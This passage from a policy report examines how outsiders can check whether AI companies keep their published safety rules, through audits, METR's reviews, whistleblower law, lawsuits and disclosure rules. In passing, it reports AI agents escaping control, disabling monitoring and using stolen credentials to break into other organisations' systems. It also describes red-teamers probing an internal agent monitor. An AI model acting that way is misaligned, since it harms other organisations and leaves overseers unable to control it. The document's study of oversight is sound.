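Her chance of finding both is also 23 per cent. In the remaining 55 per cent of cases she finds only one, and might report it as an isolated lapse. Checking nine releases would cut the chance of missing both to 4.5 per cent, but if there were only one breach, she would still miss it a quarter of the time. She should check all twelve, because there are so few and the stakes in each are so high.

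For smaller decisions, she could check a random sample along with some she picks deliberately. A company is more likely to break a rule when following it would hurt its business, so she should look closely at models that came near a threshold shortly before a planned launch. She shouldn't use the cases she picked to estimate how often Larkfield breaks its rules, because she chose them for being suspicious.

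### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues define a compliance review as an outside check of whether a company follows its own framework. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the danger.

Outside audits are expected to have three benefits. Staff are likely to follow the rules more carefully if they know someone will check, as research on audits in other fields has found. Outsiders get evidence that doesn't come from the company. Directors and senior managers learn what happens in parts of the company they rarely see. Rivals may also benefit, since a company that believes its competitors are keeping their promises has less reason to rush.

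An outside audit takes money and staff time, and it can lead to bad publicity or leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by vetting reviewers, tracking which files they open, and showing them the most sensitive documents only on site.

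A reviewer can also miss a breach, and directors and the public will then feel safer than they should. Homewood and colleagues propose three levels of ambition for reviews, and the choice among them largely determines which gaps a reviewer could find.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and several kinds of expert |
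| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes, executive interviews | Also internal procedures, approval emails and staff interviews | Also message threads, system logs and tests of the models |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A simple set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
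| If the company fails | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

At Larkfield, a minimalist reviewer would hear about the testing promise from executives but probably never see the instruction that undermines it. A reviewer at the middle level would read the instruction and could ask the testers whether they used it. A comprehensive review is better suited to finding a practice that staff keep out of formal documents, because it includes message threads, which may show people agreeing to cut a test short.

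The paper suggests pairing firms because no single kind of reviewer has all the skills needed. The large accounting firms know how to check compliance and guard secrets, but they know little about the most capable AI models. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand those models but are weaker at checking compliance and guarding secrets. As of 2025, they had never done a compliance review.

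Another weakness of a yearly schedule is that people may behave better when a review is due. Reviewing before each major release would make this an advantage, because good behaviour matters most then. Companies would probably resist such reviews because they could delay a launch.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check AI companies' claims and judge their practices against the companies' own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how it makes safety decisions. Like financial auditors, they would tell readers how much confidence to place in their conclusions.

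The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on that information and examine more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, for frontier developers generally. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors have more access to non-public information and depend less on the company's statements.

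An auditor could rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, for both technical and organisational reasons. An auditor today can therefore find a second rule that a company has left in its files or is willing to discuss, but can't rule out one that the company is determined to hide. An honest auditor would state this limit next to the report's conclusion.

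Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire. An auditor might confirm in March that Larkfield monitors all its internal models, and in April an engineer might switch off monitoring for a new model. The auditor would list the conditions her conclusion depends on, and readers would stop relying on it if any of those conditions no longer held.

Both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether audits make AI companies keep their promises. Both have co-authors from METR, which could take part in the proposed audits. The papers' evidence comes mainly from other industries, where auditors usually have established standards. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", much as Edelman's work on symbolic compliance would predict.

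### What Anthropic lets outsiders check

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a third party to review the company's compliance roughly once a year. The review covers the policy's main procedural commitments and explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". For instance, a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report without assessing whether the report's argument was sound. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results of these reviews, and the company does not appear to have published any.

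External review of the Risk Reports is a separate process that does examine substance. Reviewers receive a version with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are fair and whether the removed material bears on any disagreement. Reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

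Anthropic must arrange such a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition.

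Reviewers can criticise a decision but usually see the report too late to influence it. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, usually after the two executives have approved it, and then asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

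METR has done most of the published reviews, several of them before the policy required any. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by undermining work from within. The reviewers used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, covering both the original text and a revised draft from Anthropic.

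METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and so posed very little risk of automating research. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

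Inadequate support doesn't make a conclusion false. Still, a review limited to procedure could have passed this report, because Anthropic had carried out an assessment and published its reasoning. The actual review came out in May, three months after Anthropic released the model. It prompted changes to the report that may improve later decisions, but it came too late to affect the decision to release this model.

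### A public version and a private version

A reviewer who reads both the public and private versions of a report can compare what a company tells the public with what it tells its own people. METR made this comparison in its review of the August 2026 Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

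The number matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, but it left out the admission that Anthropic might already have passed the factor of two, which employees with the private version could read. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is a case of acoustic separation but not quite a text gap, because the rule was the same for everyone and only the information about it differed. Outsiders learned of the difference only because a reviewer had both texts.

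METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

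Readers can't check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

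Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. His commercial argument for the redactions has some force, because a rival could learn from a detailed account of which research methods had worked. But the same argument would justify redacting almost anything interesting about automated research, so an outsider needs to judge each use of it.

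### METR inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team more access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

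METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. According to a Ukrainian report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Syzov, 2026), Anthropic can still demand redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

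These categories let Anthropic remove less than the terms of the November assessment did, which covered anything non-public. If later reports have far fewer gaps, the new terms will have made a difference.

Evaluators who share an office with the safety team are well placed to discover unwritten rules. They can hear someone ask how a phrase was interpreted last time, and they can notice when a required meeting doesn't take place. In September, Amodei said the role of such evaluators includes checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments. By early November, METR had published reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments and of its systems for monitoring AI agents, but no general review of whether the company follows its policy.

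Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Homewood and colleagues judged in 2025 that consulting firms knew little about the main AI risks, so METR's findings will probably carry more weight than Accenture's on technical questions.

### What other companies allow

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see unpublished material for a joint study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and gave it more direct access and editorial independence than it had received in earlier projects. METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided what non-public evidence the public report could include but had no say over the rest. METR was studying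 whether AI agents might cause harm inside a company, so this wasn't a compliance review of the four frameworks.

OpenAI later let one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had allowed a similar test in March. Such tests can reveal a practice gap that documents would not show, because a company may sincerely report that it monitors its models even though the monitor misses what it is supposed to catch.

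Auditors may get more access. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each company would still negotiate what the evaluators can see, and evaluators who only test finished models wouldn't learn how executives decide to release them.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who already knows about a second rule can point the auditor to the right meeting or document, which saves searching thousands of files. But her account may be incomplete or mistaken, and people with grievances are more likely to come forward, so the auditor should use her account to decide where to look and then check the records.

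California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

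Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least every three months. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

These protections have four important limits.

- They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on advertising tools and overhears executives agreeing to skip a test isn't included, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a violation of law to the government.
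- The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or outside auditors. A Larkfield tester who tells the auditor about the one-week instruction therefore can't count on these provisions.
- Breaking a voluntary framework may not break the law, particularly at a company with a separate compliance framework. The employee would then have to show that she reasonably believed there was a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult if the breach concerns one skipped test.
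- The protections are for employees, so they probably don't cover contractors or evaluators from another organisation who work in the company's offices.

Anthropic's policy fills some of these gaps. Staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

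However, non-disparagement and confidentiality are different obligations. An employee may be free to say she thinks a release was unsafe but still have to keep the test results secret. Anthropic also decides whether a report is substantiated, and if it is, Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious breach but isn't required to.

### Auditors who need the company's permission

An outside auditor depends on the company for access and sometimes for income. Homewood and colleagues point out that wanting to keep a large client can make an audit firm's conclusions too favourable, and that a small firm may be especially reluctant to lose one. A nonprofit that takes no fee can still lose its access and the research that depends on it.

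Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports address some of these conflicts. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor.

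Some critics think METR is still too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. Anthropic compared the October arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but its arrangement with METR is voluntary, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

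METR's record answers part of this criticism. It published an unfavourable finding about the February Risk Report, told readers how much Anthropic had redacted in November, and still received wider access between the two. It had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. But METR hasn't yet had to report that Anthropic broke its policy in a way that would stop a profitable release. Having to report that would be a much harder test of its independence.

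Auditors can also learn from a company's refusals to share information. During METR's assessment of the research speed-up, Anthropic could decline individual requests. If evaluators published a list of such refusals, even in general terms, readers could see whether the company had withheld details about its technology or records of how it made its decisions.

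## What could keep the published rule and the real one together?

An auditor who finds a second rule at Larkfield can report it, but the executives may not change anything. They are more likely to change if the finding could lose them money, delay a launch or get them fired. In 2026, state governments and advocacy groups began trying to impose such consequences on AI companies, mostly on OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. Their lawsuits give some indication of what plaintiffs will allege, but are too recent to show much about what courts will enforce.

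| Who sued | When (2026) | Whom | Main legal theories | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, nuisance | Penalties and limits on collecting children's data |
| Eight other states | 14 October | OpenAI | Consumer protection | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages |
| Four advocacy groups | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Unfair competition | A halt to further development |
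| California | 16 November | OpenAI's foundation and its company | Unfair competition, nuisance | Court-ordered changes, penalties, restitution and profits |

### California's case against OpenAI

California can penalise a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its published framework, but it does not appear to have brought any case under that law since it took effect in January. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and wider monitoring of whether the AI industry obeys California law. But when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older statutes. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites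 only the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

Bonta may have had practical reasons. The state had already concluded that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and OpenAI worded parts of its compliance framework loosely. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill and sign a narrower one.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the state's allegations by legal theory.

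- OpenAI allegedly deceived the public with misleading statements about the safety of its models. The state also counts as deception the stolen credentials and impersonation that OpenAI's agents used to enter other organisations' systems.
- OpenAI allegedly acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.
- OpenAI allegedly created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

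The deception claim bears most directly on published rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even without intent. A court applying this test would ask roughly what a careful outside reader would think the company had promised. If California wins on this theory, it could penalise companies for misleading statements in voluntary policies and blog posts, which SB 53 may not fully cover.

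The state has not yet proved any of this. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

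Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 such cases. Even if these figures are right, OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, such as a narrower definition of the incidents worth publishing. The state would need the company's internal criteria to find out.

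The state says it has had trouble getting such material. In principle, an investigator with a subpoena has more power than an auditor who needs the company's permission. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

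The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court could count misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by treating each of many thousands of deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh as a violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices. The order could matter more than the money, because a judge can punish a company for disobeying it.

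### The other states

Before California acted, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August from the attorneys general of fifteen states, who warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told OpenAI to preserve its policies and procedures for testing models safely, and any internal complaints or recommendations about safeguards. An auditor looking for a text gap would want the same documents. The letter made it riskier for OpenAI to lose these documents, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but it didn't require the company to hand them over.

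The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so responsibly. They made this request without a court order, and complying would have left OpenAI without tests it uses to find out whether a model has reached its Critical threshold.

Six of the fifteen states were among the eight that sued OpenAI in October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Most of the alleged harms come from what ChatGPT says in conversations, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that the states also object to the company's hacking agents. Some of the states want courts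 to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values, a far stricter rule than any in OpenAI's framework.

These cases will test whether a state can enforce a general assurance. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general as saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it gives people dangerous advice. Many more people have heard that kind of claim than have read the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. The threat is serious because similar consumer-protection claims won $942 million from Meta, though this coalition is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

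Florida has used the widest range of legal theories. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, and others allege negligence, defective products, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. An executive who might have to pay himself has a stronger reason to care about a broken promise than one whose company would pay for him.

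### A promise in exchange for approval

A government can also obtain an enforceable promise when a company needs something from it. In 2025, OpenAI needed the California and Delaware attorneys general to accept its restructuring. The California attorney general's office investigated for a year and a half and negotiated concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized", according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a *Politico* story, describes the agreement with OpenAI as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

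This promise, unlike the Preparedness Framework, is one OpenAI can't weaken by itself. But the agreement didn't prevent the Hugging Face break-in nine months later, and it isn't one of the two legal grounds on the title page of California's complaint. A promise to have a committee review each model is easy to keep even if the committee reviews badly. This approach also depends on timing, because a state has much less bargaining power once the restructuring is complete.

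### Private lawsuits

Four advocacy groups, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued in November without waiting for a government to act. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the five companies "have no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". They want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

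This allegation amounts to a claim that the companies' safety frameworks are inadequate, so a company could lose even if it fully complied with its own. The companies can reply that their frameworks, tests and safeguards are a plan, and that these have sometimes led them to delay models. A judge would then have to decide whether the plan is realistic, and experts disagree about that.

In their complaint, the plaintiff groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". A company that had been less candid about risk would have given them less to quote.

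Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the state of California, have had to show that unfair competition cost them money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court let organisations count resources they spent responding to a practice that threatened their existing mission. That may help the four groups, but a court could still hesitate to stop five companies' research over what a few nonprofits spent.

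### Investors

A company that sells shares to the public takes on further duties to tell the truth. Under US securities law, it files a registration statement before the sale, and investors can sue if that document contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors can also be liable unless they took reasonable care to check the document.

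This gives executives a strong reason to disclose bad news. Anthropic used such a filing in November 2026 to announce that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Platkin LLP cites another warning in the same filing, that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry may be able to cover. If Anthropic had told investors it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it, the investors could have sued once the truth came out and the shares fell.

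But securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Suppose Larkfield skips its outside tests, releases a model early and makes an extra $50 million. Its shareholders gain, at least until someone discovers that it skipped the tests. If the unsafe model harms people who own no shares and the share price doesn't change, the shareholders have no loss to recover.

Courts may also treat a company's rules as aspirations. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's published ethics code. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, reasoning that such a code sets out how people should behave and doesn't guarantee that they will. Courts might treat a safety framework with specific commitments differently. Unlike "we take safety seriously," a sentence such as "no model has been released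 without outside tests" is a factual claim that Larkfield's investors could show to be false.

### Changing how companies make their rules

Lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong. Companies could act earlier by adopting five practices that would make a second rule harder to create or hide, and lawmakers could require most of them.

A company could publish its reasons for each release decision. Larkfield would state which thresholds it considered, what results it needed, what it found, who recommended release and who made the decision. It would do the same when it decided that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's system cards already contain some of this, but OpenAI published no pass mark for Astra's safeguards. Over several releases, readers could work out the rule the executives were really using, much as lawyers work out rules from judges'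 opinions. But executives might decide for one reason and then publish a more respectable one, so an auditor would need to compare the published explanation with messages from the time of the decision.

A company could also announce any loosening of its rules well before the change takes effect. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published five revisions that each loosened a rule 1 to 52 days before a model release. With a 60-day notice period, the old wording would have applied to each of those releases. The company could still tighten a rule immediately, and could make emergency repairs if it reported them afterwards. A notice period would not have delayed the release that came before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but it would have given critics two months to respond before the company gave up its general promise to hold back.

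Notice works only if the company changes the text, which OpenAI didn't do in the Codex dispute. Board approval of exceptions has the same weakness, because someone must first recognise that a decision is an exception. At Anthropic, executives judge whether an argument about rivals is important enough to need approval. A better rule would treat any unpublished interpretation that reduces safeguards as an exception, which the board must approve and the company must add to a public list before releasing the model. Directors may still approve too much, since they also want the company to succeed, but they would be told about each exception.

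A company could also have one authoritative document, so that readers and employees know which rules apply, although lawyers might then remove the best promises. A company that wants to keep separate voluntary and compliance frameworks could instead state in each that the stricter rule applies whenever they differ. That would make it hard to defend a decision by citing whichever document was more convenient.

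None of these practices would reveal a lobbying gap. To reveal one, a company could publish a page that lists its main commitments and, next to each, the bills it has taken a position on, the amendments it requested and its reasons. The page should include the positions of trade associations the company funds. Otherwise, Larkfield could leave the unpopular requests to its association. Courts can do little about the gap, because the First Amendment protects a company's right to ask lawmakers for almost anything. A law requiring such a page could face a constitutional challenge for the same reason, so investors and customers may have to ask for the page.

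### Does punishment produce vaguer promises?

A serious objection to enforcing companies' promises is that if the state punishes companies only for breaking their own rules, their lawyers will write rules that are harder to break.

In an example with invented numbers, Larkfield has to choose between two promises about its next model: a precise one, "an outside organisation will finish testing every model before we release it", and a vague one, "we will carry out appropriate testing". The outside testers are late, and waiting for them would cost Larkfield $20 million. If it releases the model without waiting, the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of finding out. The regulator then has a 90 per cent chance of proving a breach of the precise promise, but only a 10 per cent chance with the vague one. The chance of a penalty is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent under the precise promise and 0.5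 × 0.1 = 5 per cent under the vague one.

| | Precise promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty for releasing early | 45% | 5% |
| Expected penalty if the fine is $1 million | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| Larkfield's cheaper choice | Release early | Release early |
| Expected penalty if the fine is $100 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| Larkfield's cheaper choice | Wait, at a cost of $20 million | Release early |

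A fine of $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, is too small to make Larkfield wait under either promise. A fine of $100 million would make it keep the precise promise, but would also make the vague promise more attractive. When the testers are late, vagueness saves Larkfield $400,000 under the smaller fine. Under the larger one, it saves $15 million, because Larkfield can risk an expected penalty of $5 million instead of waiting, which would cost $20 million. Heavier fines therefore make a company more likely to keep a precise promise but less likely to make one, unless customers and staff value precision enough to offset what vagueness saves.

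The record is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. Anyone could check xAI's numerical limit on lying, whereas OpenAI could defend its decision about GPT-5.3-Codex partly by calling its own wording ambiguous. But xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so companies have other reasons to be vague.

Enforcement could discourage disclosure in a similar way. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's own announcement that its agents had been able to disable monitoring. Other companies may decide to publish less about their failures. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring all companies to report the same kinds of incidents, and by penalizing a company less if it reports a problem promptly than if it hides it.

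A law could answer the objection about vagueness by setting minimum content for a framework. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, but a company can satisfy much of the list with general language. Lawmakers could require the company to name the people who decide, state which test results would block a release, and explain what happens if a test is late. Larkfield could then no longer write "appropriate testing", but it could write "an outside organisation will test each model for at least one hour", which is precise and easy to keep but almost useless. Requiring detail can therefore produce a promise that is specific but weak, though outsiders can at least see what is wrong with it.

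Regulators could also demand more detail without waiting for a new law. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and government bodies check the companies' claims. This works only if the claims are specific enough to check. The study also warns that governments can lock in ineffective rules by acting too early, which suggests that regulators should ask for specific evidence and procedures before they prescribe particular safeguards. Since the study was completed, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

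Companies may resist in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the law is an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Disclosing release procedures would reveal less commercially valuable information than disclosing training data, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. Regulators could also receive the full details privately, as they do in Europe.

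Courts could make vagueness less profitable by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them. Judges often do this with contracts, on the grounds that the writer could have been clearer. Suppose a court read "appropriate testing" as a careful customer would, and this raised the regulator's chance of proving a breach from one in ten to eight in ten. With the $100 million fine, the expected penalty for an early release would be 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million = $40 million. Larkfield would then wait for the testers under either promise, so the vague wording would save it nothing. Judges may be reluctant to read promises this way when the state seeks a penalty, because people should normally be able to tell in advance what will get them fined.

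The most complete answer is to judge companies partly by standards they didn't write. California's unfairness claim against OpenAI depends on whether the safeguards matched the risk, and Florida's negligence claims depend on whether the company took reasonable care. A company can't remove either duty by drafting its framework cleverly. These standards are vague too, but their vagueness burdens the company, which has a reason to be cautious if it can't tell exactly how much risk a court will accept. The drawback is that judges would decide after the harm, with hindsight and little technical training.

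A detailed standard from an independent body would give companies more warning. Engineers work to such standards for aircraft and nuclear plants, but nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for AI models. Most of the people who understand the models best also work for the companies that would have to meet the standard.
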